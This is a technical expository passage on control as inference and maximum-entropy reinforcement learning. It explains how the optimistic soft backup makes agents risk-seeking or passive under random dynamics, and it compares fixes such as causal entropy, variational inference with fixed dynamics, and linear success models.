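The standard test case in control engineering has linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. Optimism is less obvious there because it makes the agent passive.

Take a state that is a single number and should be near zero. Let the value of the next state be −½P x'², where P measures how much deviations matter. Without noise the next state would be m, and noise with variance Σ is added to that. The ordinary average is

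E[V(x')] = −½P m² − ½P Σ

Noise lowers the value by a constant that no action can change, so the best action is the same as it would be without noise. The soft maximum gives instead

α log E[exp(V(x')/α)] = −½P̃ m² − (α/2) log(1 + PΣ/α)

1/P̃ = 1/P + Σ/α

The noise reduces P to P̃, so the agent has less reason to correct deviations. *Advancing Trajectory Optimization with Approximate Inference* (Watson and Peters, 2021) gives the same formula for states with many dimensions, where P and Σ are matrices.

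For a concrete case, let the action u move the state from x to x + u before the noise arrives, at a cost of ½u², and set P = Σ = 1. The best action is u = −kx, where the feedback gain k equals P̃/(1 + P̃):

| Backup | P̃ | Feedback gain k |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected, any α | 1 | 0.50 |
| Optimistic, α = 10 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Optimistic, α = 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Optimistic, α = 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

At α = 1 the agent corrects a third of each deviation when it should correct half, which makes the part of the cost that it can influence 11% higher. At α = 0.1 it barely acts. (These are average actions. The posterior policy also adds randomness around them, and more of it than the corrected policy does.)

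The tilted dynamics explain the passivity. They shrink the expected next state from m to m/(1 + PΣ/α), so at α = 1 the model predicts that chance will halve it. Watson and colleagues find the same shrinkage in a one-step example. They point out that when the noise is large compared with the temperature, the control cannot be optimized, because the inferred state is already close to its target whatever the agent does.

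Peter Whittle, who extended Jacobson's work in 1981, interpreted the noise in such problems as a second player. Completing the square shows why this works:

−½P̃ m² = max over w of { −½P(m + w)² − α w²/(2Σ) }

The second player shifts the state by w and incurs a penalty of α w²/(2Σ), which is α times the KL divergence between the shifted noise and the true noise. When the exponent is positive, this player pushes the state towards zero, so the agent can rely on it for some of the control. The player is hostile when the exponent is negative, and the agent must then use stronger feedback. These are the cooperative and noncooperative games that Jacobson found.

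In the hostile case, the formula becomes 1/P̃ = 1/P − Σ/α, which breaks down once PΣ reaches α. Beyond that point the second player can do unlimited damage. Watson and colleagues mention this numerical fragility as a drawback of risk-averse control. In the helpful case, the computation runs without breaking down but returns a controller that is too weak, so the optimistic error is easier to overlook in practice.

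Watson and colleagues interpret the weaker gains as an instance of the "turn-off phenomenon", already known to control engineers, in which controllers act less under uncertainty. They see some use in this, because a controller that acts less where uncertainty reflects errors in a learned model may avoid exploiting those errors. They also argue that optimism speeds up the search for a good trajectory in nonlinear problems by pulling it towards the desired states. This is a reason to use optimism inside an optimizer, but it doesn't make the resulting values accurate.

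Watson and Peters have some experimental evidence on how much optimism hurts performance. They compared planning that included the noise with planning that ignored it on two simulated pendulum swing-up tasks, one with the pendulum mounted on a cart. With their preferred controller, which relies less on feedback far from the planned path, ignoring the noise worked better on both tasks. On the cart task, the middle 80% of costs ran from 81,830 to 83,870 when the plan ignored the noise and from 85,060 to 87,430 when it included it. They suggest that weakened feedback may be part of the reason, and that their approximate inference was also less accurate under noise. With an ordinary feedback controller on the cart task, including the noise worked much better, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of optimism.

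### When the reward is pass or fail

Deterministic dynamics are not the only exception. A less obvious one arises when a run can end in only two ways, earning a reward of b if it passes and nothing if it fails. Then

E[exp(R/α)] = 1 + P(pass) × (exp(b/α) − 1)

Both this and the expected reward, b × P(pass), rise with the probability of passing, so the two criteria rank all policies identically at every temperature. Risk attitude matters only when there is a trade-off, such as between a likely small prize and an unlikely large one.

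The action probabilities still differ. Suppose one action passes with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.3, and passing earns a reward of 5. At α = 1, the corrected agent takes the better action 95% of the time and the optimistic agent takes it 75% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, the corrected agent's probability of taking it approaches 100%, but the optimistic agent's stays at about 75% because its odds approach the ratio of the two pass probabilities, three to one. Picking the action with the highest Q would fix the optimistic agent's choice in this example.

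It wouldn't fix every pass/fail problem, because the posterior policy's values assume that later actions come from the prior. Suppose action A passes with probability 0.5 whatever the agent does next, while action B leads to a choice among ten actions, one of which always passes and nine of which always fail. B is better for an agent that can choose well. But under a uniform prior, the optimistic calculation gives B only a one-in-ten chance of passing, so it ranks A higher at every temperature. It penalizes having to pick the right action out of ten as much as needing a one-in-ten stroke of luck. The corrected backup penalizes the choice but averages over the luck. With the same prior and a reward of 5 for passing, it ranks B higher at α = 1, and by a wider margin at lower temperatures.

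### Comparing kinds of inference

*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) compares several calculations that researchers have called "planning as inference". It writes each one as a maximization over a distribution q of states and actions. In our notation, every version contains the same two terms, E_q[R] and −α times the KL divergence between the dynamics in q and the true dynamics. The versions differ only in how they treat the entropy of q. All of them therefore let the agent assume favorable transitions in exchange for a penalty, and the trade-off depends on how the version treats entropy.

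The table applies each kind of inference to the running gamble at α = 1:

| Kind of inference | How it treats actions and outcomes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal, with a uniform prior | averages over actions and outcomes | 3.27 |
| Maximum a posteriori (MAP) | picks the single best trajectory, weighted by its probability | 3.80 |
| Marginal MAP | picks a fixed sequence of actions, averages over outcomes | 3.81 |
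| Planning | picks a policy, averages over outcomes | 3.81 |
| Marginal, without a prior | sums over actions, averages over outcomes | 3.96 |

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that the values always come in this order, except that MAP and marginal inference with a uniform prior can come in either order. The MAP value is the earlier bound, v − α log(1/p), applied to the win. Marginal MAP equals planning here because there is only one decision. In longer problems its value can be lower than planning's, because it fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance instead of choosing each one based on what has happened so far. When the dynamics are deterministic, MAP, marginal MAP and planning all give the same value, because the actions determine what happens.

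The ranking measures closeness to the "planning" value, which is the best achievable exponential utility. In the example, all five values exceed 2, the best achievable expected reward, so a method can rank highly and still be risk-seeking. Because the planning version uses a hard maximum over actions, raising the temperature removes its risk-seeking without making the actions random. In the limit, it becomes the standard linear program for maximizing expected reward. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) restates the result and also interprets the temperature as a setting for risk attitude.

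To test the ranking, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues generated 5,000 small decision problems with four time steps, two possible actions and states made up of several yes/no variables, and varied how random the dynamics were. The problems were small enough to solve exactly, so the researchers could check each method's estimate of the best utility and the quality of its next action. Their method, value belief propagation, approximates planning inference by passing messages between the variables. It beat every other kind of inference, even those computed exactly, when the dynamics were highly random. Exact MAP and marginal MAP did better when the dynamics were nearly deterministic, because the approximation then caused more error than using the wrong kind of inference.

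Each of these problems had a single reward of 1, for getting one variable into the right state at the last step. With an all-or-nothing reward, exponential utility and expected reward agree on the best policy, so a method can do badly here without favoring long shots. The experiment therefore measures failure under randomness more than risk attitude.

A hand-built problem shows one way this happens. An agent must end at a goal location. If it keeps full control of its movements, the right last move depends on where it is. It can instead give up control, so that any move leads to the goal, but then it gets only a third of the reward. Value belief propagation kept control and earned 1. A planner based on marginal MAP did not account for its ability to react later, so it gave up control and earned 0.33, even though it replanned at every step. This planner was too cautious, which is the opposite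 of the error in the running gamble.

They also ran six sets of ten tasks from a 2011 planning competition, with 30 simulations per task. The new methods were competitive with the best existing ones on the four sets that were nearly deterministic. On the other two, a version of the Game of Life and a task of keeping a computer network running, they clearly beat a strong planner based on marginal MAP. These tasks had rewards at every step, so risk attitude could have mattered, but both that planner and the new methods ran at or near the risk-neutral limit. The difference between them therefore again reflects how well they handled randomness.

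## Causal entropy: keeping knowledge of the future out of the action model

One fix for the optimistic backup came from research on inverse reinforcement learning. This method starts with recordings of an expert, such as a driver, and looks for a reward function that explains the expert's behavior. This requires a model of how rewards lead to actions. An early and influential model used the optimistic backup whenever outcomes were random.

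### Matching the expert's features

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) assumes that the reward of a state is a weighted sum of known features. For a taxi driver, the features of a road segment might be its speed limit and number of lanes. Let f(τ) be the total features along a trajectory τ and θ the unknown weights, so the return is R(τ) = θ·f(τ). A model whose average f(τ) equals the expert's also has the same average return as the expert, whatever the true weights are.

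Many distributions over trajectories match the same features. Ziebart and colleagues pick the one with the highest entropy, because it expresses no preference beyond the match. When the dynamics are deterministic, the result is

P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. There is no temperature because the weights already set the scale of the rewards, so α = 1 throughout this section. To fit the weights, the algorithm raises the weight of any feature that the expert collects more of than the model does, and lowers the others. This is also how one would maximize the likelihood of the demonstrations.

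The experiment used GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The model's predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the real ones, compared with 75.3% for an earlier method, maximum margin planning. The experiment treated the road network as deterministic, because a driver who turns left reliably ends up on the road to the left, so it did not use the part of the paper that deals with chance.

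### The simplifying assumption for random dynamics

To handle chance, Ziebart and colleagues imagine that it settles in advance where every action would lead. Let o be one complete set of such results. Given o, the problem is deterministic and the formula above applies. Averaging over all the possibilities gives

P(τ) = sum over o compatible with τ of P(o) exp(R(τ)) / Z(o)

This sum is usually too large to compute. They therefore assume that randomness has a limited effect on behavior and that Z(o) is the same for every o, which leaves

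P(τ) ≈ (1/Z) × exp(R(τ)) × (product over steps of p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t))

We call this the path model. It is the same as the posterior from control as inference with a uniform prior over actions, and its backward pass is the optimistic backup.

The assumption fails badly in the running gamble, where Z(o) is 155.8 if the gamble would win and 8.4 if it would lose. Without the approximation, the agent in effect knows the result beforehand. It gambles 95% of the time when it would win and 12% of the time when it would lose, so it wins 77% of its gambles. Its overall probability of gambling, 0.37, is therefore misleadingly close to the corrected backup's 0.38. With the approximation, the agent gambles with probability 0.86 and wins 98.5% of its gambles. Both win rates are far above the true 30% chance of winning.

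Recent work still uses the formula. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents it for stochastic environments. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) gives it as the trajectory distribution of an optimal maximum-entropy policy, which is correct only when the dynamics are deterministic.

### Entropy that the agent does not control

The entropy of a whole trajectory includes randomness from the environment. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split it with the chain rule. Leaving out discounting and the randomness of the starting state,

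H(τ) = (sum over steps of H(a_t|s_t)) + (sum over steps of H(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t))

The agent controls the first sum through its choice of action in each state. The second sum is transition entropy, so an agent that maximizes the total has a reason to choose actions with unpredictable results. For example, an action that leads to any of ten equally good states, with equal probability, earns a bonus of log 10, or about 2.3, without leading to a better state. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues call this "bonus entropy" in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018).

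*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes risk-seeking to this extra entropy, but that explanation doesn't quite fit the path model, whose error is different. In the running gamble, adding the transition entropy of 0.61 raises the gamble's value from 1.5 to 2.11, while the path model raises it to 3.81. But with ten equally good next states, the path model adds nothing, because the probability-weighted soft maximum of equal values is that same value.

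The difference comes from the dynamics in the path model's formula. As Osa and colleagues point out, the agent in this model acts as though log p(s'|s,a) were part of its reward. When transitions follow the true dynamics, that term averages to minus the transition entropy, which cancels the bonus. The agent can still assume better transitions than the true ones, though it then incurs the KL penalty described earlier. The model must therefore hold the transitions to their true probabilities as well as remove transition entropy from the objective.

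### Conditioning only on what has happened

Another way to leave out transition entropy is to model the actions given the states. The usual conditional probability of an action sequence is

P(a_1,…,a_T | s_1,…,s_T) = product over t of P(a_t | s_1,…,s_T, a_1,…,a_{t−1})

In this model, each action depends on the entire state sequence, including states the agent has not yet reached. Suppose someone must call heads or tails before a coin lands, and the next state records the result. A model of this form can make the call match the coin every time.

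Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, replace this with the causally conditioned probability, which they take from the theory of directed information developed by Marko and Massey:

P(A‖S) = product over t of P(a_t | s_1,…,s_t, a_1,…,a_{t−1})

The double bar in P(A‖S) means that each action depends on states only up to the present. Causal entropy is the average of −log P(A‖S), which is the sum of the entropies of the actions, each given what the agent knew when it acted. In a Markov decision process with a Markov policy, this is the sum of H(a_t|s_t), the same entropy that appears in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

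Causal entropy is never less than conditional entropy, because extra information about the future can only reduce uncertainty. In the running gamble, the final state reveals which action the agent took, so the conditional entropy is zero for every policy and maximizing it would accomplish nothing. The causal entropy of the corrected policy, by contrast, is 0.66.

### Why the average moves outside the exponential

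Ziebart and colleagues maximize causal entropy subject to matching the expert's average features. They take the dynamics as given, so only the action probabilities can vary. With one multiplier for each feature, the problem becomes

maximize over π: H(A‖S) + θ·(model's average features − expert's average features)

The multipliers θ act as reward weights. For fixed θ, this is the entropy-regularized objective from the first section with r(s,a) = θ·f(s,a).

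Changing π(a|s) affects the reward and entropy at that step, and also the average of everything that follows. Setting the derivative to zero gives

log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + E[later rewards and later −log π terms | s,a] + a constant for each state

If V(s') is the expected reward plus entropy from s' onwards, the middle term is the average of V(s') under the dynamics. The constant must make the action probabilities add up to 1. The solution is therefore the corrected backup, Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s')], where V(s) is the soft maximum of Q over actions and π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), as before.

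The path model produces the optimistic backup because its unknowns are the probabilities of whole trajectories. Its derivative condition sets log P(τ) separately for each trajectory, lucky or unlucky. The probability of an action is then a sum over trajectories, which averages exponentials over outcomes. With causal entropy, the unknown is the probability of an action, and the average over outcomes is taken before the exponential. The variational derivation in the next section gives the same backup.

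The table applies each model to the running gamble. In the two middle rows, the agent acts as if it wins more often than the true odds allow:

| Model | Probability of gambling | Wins per gamble in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory entropy, true dynamics | 0.53 | 30% |
| Path model before the approximation | 0.37 | 77% |
| Path model | 0.86 | 98.5% |
| Causal entropy | 0.38 | 30% |

*Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the 2008 and 2010 models are identical when the dynamics are deterministic.

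In their derivation, Ziebart and colleagues treat the problem as convex in the whole product P(A‖S), meaning that every local optimum is also a global one. Gleave and Toyer point out that it generally isn't convex in the separate probabilities π_t(a|s), because a trajectory's probability multiplies them together. Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2024), in *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games*, recover convexity for games with very many players by optimizing how often each state and action occur together.

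The expert's average features must also be achievable under the true dynamics, and they may not be if the expert was lucky. If an expert takes the running gamble five times and wins four, the average payoff is 4, but no policy can average more than 2. The path model could match 4 by giving wins a higher probability than they really have. Ziebart and colleagues avoid the problem by using the known dynamics to compute the expert's average features as well as the model's. In the example, each gamble then counts as 1.5, its true average, instead of its actual payoff.

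The later paper *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2013) describes the method as estimating an unknown process, the expert, from its interactions with a known one, the environment. The method therefore infers only the expert's behavior.

### An agent that pays for its next state

The 2010 paper compares causal entropy with what it calls a latent CRF. A conditional random field, or CRF, is a standard model for labeling sequences that takes the whole sequence of observations as known. The latent version averages over the observations that have not yet arrived. Applied to decisions, it gives the path model, and Ziebart and colleagues write its backup as

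Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log (sum over s' of exp(V(s') + log p(s'|s,a)))

When the probability is inside the exponent, the agent selects its next state subject to a penalty of log(1/p(s'|s,a)), which is larger for less likely states. This is the same penalty for luck as in the previous section.

Gleave and Toyer illustrate the consequence with an example simplified from Ziebart's thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). An agent can take a long but certain path to a goal or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a reward of −100. The path model subtracts only log 2, or 0.69, from the value of the good outcome to account for its 50% probability. The agent therefore prefers the shortcut whenever reaching the goal that way is worth at least 0.69 more than reaching it by the long path.

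To compare the two models as predictors, Ziebart and colleagues simulated a pursuit game in which three agents moved around a four-by-four grid. Each agent had its own probability of succeeding at an attempted move, from 0.2 to 1, and its own utility for sharing a square with each of the others, from −1 to 1. There was no capture, so the agents kept moving after they met. The researchers computed optimal policies for several planning horizons. At each step, an agent picked a horizon at random and took an action that was optimal for that horizon, which made its behavior somewhat unpredictable.

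The experiment used generated data for six sets of parameters. Each set had six trajectories of 40 steps, five for training and one for testing. The models were given the probability that each agent's moves would succeed and had to predict its actions. The score was perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the actions the agents took. The causal-entropy model consistently did better than the latent CRF.

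This result shows that the choice of backup affects predictions as well as theory. But the simulated agents planned with the true probabilities, so a model that assumes agents do this should have had an advantage. The test can't establish which model better describes people, who may misjudge their odds. It is also small, with only one test trajectory for each set of parameters. The paper's other experiments, on hovering a simulated helicopter and diagnosing car faults, compare causal entropy with different methods and don't address luck.

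### A guarantee against the worst case

There is also a theoretical reason to prefer causal entropy for prediction. If a model gives probability π(a|s) to the action the expert takes, its log-loss at that step is −log π(a|s), which is small for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. Ziebart and colleagues prove that the maximum causal entropy policy has the lowest worst-case expected log-loss. The worst case is taken over all expert policies that match the observed average features.

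The proof is short for a Markov decision process with a fixed starting state s_1. Let π* be the maximum causal entropy policy, and suppose the expert actually follows some other policy π with the same average features. At each step,

−log π*(a|s) = V(s) − r(s,a) − E[V(s')]

Add this up over a run and average over runs. Because the expert's next states follow the known dynamics, the intermediate values cancel, and

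expected loss of π* = V(s_1) − E_π[R]

The average return E_π[R] is θ times the average features, which are the same for every allowed π. So π* has the same expected loss whichever allowed policy the expert follows. Any other predictor has a higher loss when the expert follows π*, because expected log-loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. Therefore, no predictor has a lower worst-case loss than π*.

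The same calculation shows why the path model lacks this guarantee. Its backup adds a premium for luck, log E[exp(V(s'))] − E[V(s')], at each step. The expected loss of its policy is

V(s_1) − E_π[R] − E_π[sum of premiums]

This depends on how often the expert gambles. If two experts have the same average features, the one who gambles less often is harder for the path model to predict.

The theorem assumes that the dynamics and the average features are known exactly, whereas a learned model of the environment or a few demonstrations give only estimates. It assumes nothing about why the expert acts as they do. The guarantee on the model's predictions holds even if the expert believes in lucky streaks, as long as the actual outcomes follow the known probabilities. The weights θ, however, may then not describe what the expert wants.

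### A case for keeping the 2008 model

In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) argue that researchers gave up on the path model too soon. They derive its formula exactly, without assuming that randomness has little effect. Let q(τ) be the probability of the starting state times the transition probabilities along the trajectory τ. Among the distributions that match the expert's features, the path model is the P that minimizes KL(P‖q), which they interpret as agreeing best with the dynamics.

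This answers the complaint that the formula was only a heuristic, but it doesn't answer the objection about luck. Suppose P has action probabilities π and transition probabilities p̃, with the true starting state. The divergence then splits into two parts:

KL(P‖q) = −(causal entropy of π) + KL(p̃‖p)

with the last term summed over steps and both parts averaged over P. The path model can lower the total by accepting transitions that are somewhat wrong in return for more random actions. Its transitions agree with the dynamics only as far as that trade allows. If we require p̃ = p, the last term disappears and the problem becomes maximum causal entropy. The two models differ by this one constraint.

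Snoswell and colleagues also interpret the path model as a policy that changes over time, but when outcomes are random, usually no policy can match the model's trajectory probabilities. Gleave and Toyer observe that if a transition has probability ε, no policy can make a trajectory that contains it more likely than ε. In our example, the path model gives the winning run a probability of 0.846, but no policy can make it more likely than 0.3.

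Snoswell and colleagues also contribute an algorithm that computes exactly how often the path model visits each state. The 2008 algorithm works out the path model's action probabilities and then runs that policy through the true dynamics to count state visits. Snoswell and colleagues show that these counts are not the path model's own. Their counterexample is an environment where every action leads to every state with equal probability. Any real agent there would visit all states equally often whatever the rewards. The 2008 algorithm gives this result, but they call it incorrect. The exact algorithm instead reproduces the path model's optimism. If there are two states with rewards of 1 and 0, it puts the agent in the better one 73% of the time, although the agent's actions can't affect where it goes.

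The choice of model affects the reward learned from demonstrations. Suppose an expert follows the corrected policy in the running gamble, and the only feature is the payoff, with a true weight of 1. The expert gambles 38% of the time and receives an average payoff of 1.81. The causal-entropy model recovers the true weight from this average. The exact path model predicts an average of 4.51 at a weight of 1, so matching the expert requires lowering the weight to about 0.022. With that weight, it predicts that the expert will gamble half the time.

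Their experiments are more favorable to the exact algorithm. One used FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent crosses slippery ice to reach a goal, and measured how much value is lost by acting optimally for the learned reward instead of the true one. With 50 demonstrations, the average loss in value was 55.2 for the exact algorithm, 634.0 for the 2008 algorithm and 596.7 for a revised version of the 2008 algorithm. This is strong evidence that the exact algorithm fits the path model better, but the comparison did not include causal entropy.

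Another result from the same game fits the objection about luck. Even with more demonstrations, the exact algorithm's error did not fall to zero. Snoswell and colleagues traced this to the fact that the optimal policy reaches the goal in only about 82% of runs. When they removed the failed runs from the data, the error fell to zero. The path model describes runs conditioned on success, so one would expect it to fit better when the data contain only successes. (Removing failures may also have made the learning problem easier in other ways.)

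They also applied the algorithm to taxi routes in Porto, where it predicted the drivers' paths much better than the 2008 algorithm. That road network's transitions were deterministic, as in Pittsburgh, so the path model and causal entropy coincide there.

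## Variational inference with the dynamics held fixed, and other repairs

Causal entropy leads to the corrected backup by limiting what the agent may know when it acts. Levine derives the same backup within the inference model by approximating the posterior differently. He uses variational inference, which replaces a distribution with the closest member of a chosen family, usually to save computation. Here the choice of family also determines whether the agent can assume good luck.

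### The evidence lower bound

Let q(τ) be any distribution over trajectories. The probability of success is a sum over trajectories, so it can be written as an average under q:

log p(success) = log E_q[p(τ, success)/q(τ)] ≥ E_q[log(p(τ, success)/q(τ))]

The inequality holds because the logarithm curves downwards, so the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side is called the evidence lower bound because success is treated as the observed evidence. The gap between the two sides equals KL(q‖posterior), so raising the bound brings q closer to the posterior.

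Levine allows only those q that an agent could produce by following some policy π in the real environment:

q(τ) = p(s_1) × (product over steps of π(a_t|s_t) p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t))

The model's joint probability of a trajectory and success is

p(τ, success) = p(s_1) × (product over steps of ρ(a_t|s_t) p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t) exp(r(s_t,a_t)/α))

Dividing the second line by the first cancels the starting state and every transition probability. What remains, after taking logarithms and multiplying by α, is

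α log p(success) ≥ E_π[R] − α KL(π‖ρ)

With a uniform prior, the right-hand side is the entropy-regularized objective from the first section, apart from a constant for each step.

Levine maximizes the bound by working backwards. If V(s') is the best achievable value from the next step onwards and Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s')], the policy at state s must maximize the average of Q minus α KL(π‖ρ). By the KL identity from the first section, the maximum, V(s), is the soft maximum of Q weighted by the prior, which gives the corrected backup. The value of the next state enters as an ordinary average because the bound takes the logarithm of each trajectory's weight before averaging over the random transitions, whereas exact inference averages first.

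Because the transition probabilities cancel, an agent can estimate the bound from its own runs without knowing them, by subtracting α log π(a|s) from the reward at each step. Levine adds that the same approach allows other restrictions on q, such as Gaussian actions or a policy that sees only part of the state.

### Why a closer approximation would be worse

In most uses of variational inference, people restrict q reluctantly, and a richer family is better if they can afford it. That is the wrong way to see this restriction. The table applies different choices of q to the running gamble at α = 1, with a uniform prior. The last column gives the average reward that each policy earns at the true odds:

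| Distribution q | Chance of winning in q | Probability of gambling | Bound | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | no gambles | 0 | 1.31 | 2.00 |
| Prior policy | 30% | 0.50 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Corrected policy | 30% | 0.38 | 1.78 | 1.81 |
| Posterior policy, true odds | 30% | 0.86 | 1.28 | 1.57 |
| Best policy if q may set the odds at 60% | 60% | 0.69 | 2.48 | 1.65 |
| Exact posterior | 98.5% | 0.86 | 3.27 | 1.57 |

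The log-evidence is 3.27 and the best bound with the true dynamics is 1.78, a gap of 1.49. Keeping the gamble's true odds accounts for 0.87 of the gap, and choosing different action probabilities accounts for the other 0.62. Neither part is an error that a better algorithm should remove. Setting the chance of winning to 60% under q closes almost half of the gap, but the agent then gambles more often and earns less. Closing the gap completely brings back the optimistic agent.

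In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) write that next states under the exact posterior "conspire" to make good outcomes more likely, and they use Levine's restriction to prevent this. Levine calls the restriction "a bit unsatisfying" because it departs from ordinary graphical models, then shows that it is a standard form of variational inference. It is standard only in the sense that variational inference permits q to have this structure. The reason for choosing this structure comes from the decision problem, in which the agent controls only its actions.

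The always-safe policy earns the most reward in the table but still has a low bound, because the KL term penalizes its predictability. Rawlik and colleagues show that also restricting q to deterministic policies removes this effect. Under a uniform prior, all deterministic policies have the same penalty, so the one with the highest expected reward has the best bound. They then drop the restriction because the restricted problem is as hard to solve as the original.

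*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* and *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, both from 2026, instead credit an entropy correction with restoring expected reward. This correction turns marginal inference into the "planning" inference of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues. It removes the reward for random actions, but it maximizes expected reward only if q must also keep the true transitions. Otherwise the optimal policy is still the one for exponential utility, which at α = 1 always takes the gamble in the running example.

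Holding the dynamics fixed makes the bound unable to rank policies that sometimes fail when success is all-or-nothing. If a run that misses its goal has a success probability of exactly zero, the logarithm of that probability is minus infinity, and so is the bound for every policy that could ever miss. A policy that reaches the goal 90% of the time then scores no better than one that reaches it 30% of the time, although exact inference does distinguish them. To use the bound, one has to give failed runs a small positive probability of success, and that number determines how much a failure lowers the bound.

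### Starting from pessimistic dynamics

Arriojas, Adamczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Inference Approach for Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, keep exact inference and change the problem that it solves. Conditioning on success multiplies the probability of each next state by exp(V(s')/α), apart from a normalizing constant. They therefore begin with dynamics that are wrong by the same factor in the other direction:

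p_b(s'|s,a) = p(s'|s,a) exp(−V(s')/α) / C

where C makes the probabilities add up to 1. The posterior dynamics are then the true ones. But inference still subtracts a penalty for moving from p_b back to p, so Arriojas and colleagues add the same amount to the reward:

r_b(s,a) = r(s,a) + α KL(p‖p_b)

With both changes, the soft maximum over next states in the optimistic backup becomes −α log C, and the added reward is E[V(s')] + α log C. These terms sum to E[V(s')], which gives the corrected backup.

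For the running gamble at α = 1, the chance of winning is 0.29% in the altered model instead of 30%. Conditioning on success raises it back to 30%. The soft maximum over the altered outcomes is 0.35 and the added reward is 1.15, which add up to the correct value of 1.5.

The difficulty is that the alterations depend on V, which is itself the value function of the altered problem. Arriojas and colleagues solve the problem, update the alterations and repeat until the posterior dynamics match the true ones. They have no proof that this converges, but it did in their tests, which used small mazes with random wind and standard benchmarks with the states divided into a finite number of cells. In one maze, the wind could push the agent towards a cliff, and the optimistic agent failed to predict how often it would fall. After several updates, the optimism disappeared. The method can also be used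 to match dynamics other than the original ones. In another test, they disabled the agent's "up" action, and the method found a policy that used the wind to move up instead.

Arriojas and colleagues contrast their exact solution with variational methods, which provide only bounds. This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because the corrected backup exactly maximizes Levine's objective, even though that objective is a loose bound on the log-evidence, and both methods have the same target policy. The added reward also contains E[V(s')], the average that the corrected backup needs, so anyone who can compute this average could apply the corrected backup directly. Their method does preserve the linear structure of exact inference. For example, they solve each altered problem for very long runs by finding the dominant eigenvector of a matrix.

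### Making success linear in reward

Exponential utility came from the rule that a trajectory succeeds with probability exp(R/α). Twelve years before Levine's tutorial, Toussaint and Storkey's *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes* (2006) used a different rule. It rescaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and treated each one as the probability of a success.

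This needs a new way of combining steps. Requiring success at every step would multiply the probabilities, and a product of rewards isn't their sum. Toussaint and Storkey instead pick one step at random and ask only whether the agent succeeds there. If they pick step T with probability (1−γ)γ^T, where γ is the discount factor, then

p(success) = sum over T of (1−γ)γ^T E[r_T] = (1−γ) × (expected discounted return)

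A policy that makes success most likely therefore maximizes expected reward, however random the dynamics are.

In the running example, payoffs of 5, 2 and 0 become success probabilities of 1, 0.4 and 0. The gamble succeeds with probability 0.3 and the safe action with probability 0.4, so the safe action is better. The posterior dynamics are still tilted toward lucky transitions, because the gamble always wins when we condition on success. So tilted dynamics alone don't make the choice of policy risk-seeking, which depends on how the model converts returns into success probabilities.

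Toussaint and Storkey use expectation-maximization to find the best policy. The posterior probability of an action is proportional to its prior probability times its ordinary Q-value, with no exponential. One round lowers the probability of gambling from 0.50 to 0.43, and it takes 11 rounds for the policy to play safe 95% of the time. Toussaint and Storkey prefer a faster update that moves straight to the action with the highest Q-value. With exact inference, this is effectively policy iteration, a classical algorithm that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

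Toussaint and Storkey tested the method on a 100-by-100 maze where each action had a 20% chance of causing a random transition. In the states the agent was likely to visit, the method found the same policy as two classical algorithms, and it needed fewer evaluations of the transition probabilities. They attribute the saving to starting from a known position and ignoring unreachable parts of the maze, and they say the classical algorithms could probably do the same. The test supports the theorem but gives no reason to expect faster planning in general.

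This repair gives up the soft policy. No temperature controls how random the actions are, and the posterior after one round has no special status. That posterior also depends on where the reward scale starts. Adding 5 to every payoff before rescaling changes the probability of gambling after one round from 0.43 to 0.48, although the best policy stays the same. The model also needs bounded rewards and an extra random variable for the chosen step. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues considered a similar "selector" variable but decided against it because it would complicate their analysis. *Probabilistic inference for solving (PO)MDP's* (Toussaint, Harmeling and Storkey, 2006) extended the linear approach to problems where the agent cannot observe the whole state.

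### Inferring a whole policy

A third option keeps the exponential but applies it after averaging over chance outcomes. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* gives each deterministic policy π a probability proportional to exp(J(π)), where J(π) is its expected return and the temperature is 1. The agent then takes each action with the probability that a policy drawn from this distribution would choose it. In the running example, the deterministic policy that gambles has weight e^1.5 and the only other one has weight e², so the agent gambles with probability 0.38, as under the corrected backup.

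The paper uses a Bernoulli bandit to show how policy inference differs from control as inference. In this one-step problem, action i gives a reward of 1 with probability r_i and 0 otherwise. Policy inference and entropy-regularized learning both give action i a weight of exp(r_i). Control as inference gives it a weight of r_i e + (1 − r_i), because it exponentiates the actual reward before averaging. If two actions have success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the better action is chosen with probability 0.65 under the first rule and 0.63 under the second. The difference is small, and both rules prefer the same action because both weights increase with r_i when the reward can only be 0 or 1.

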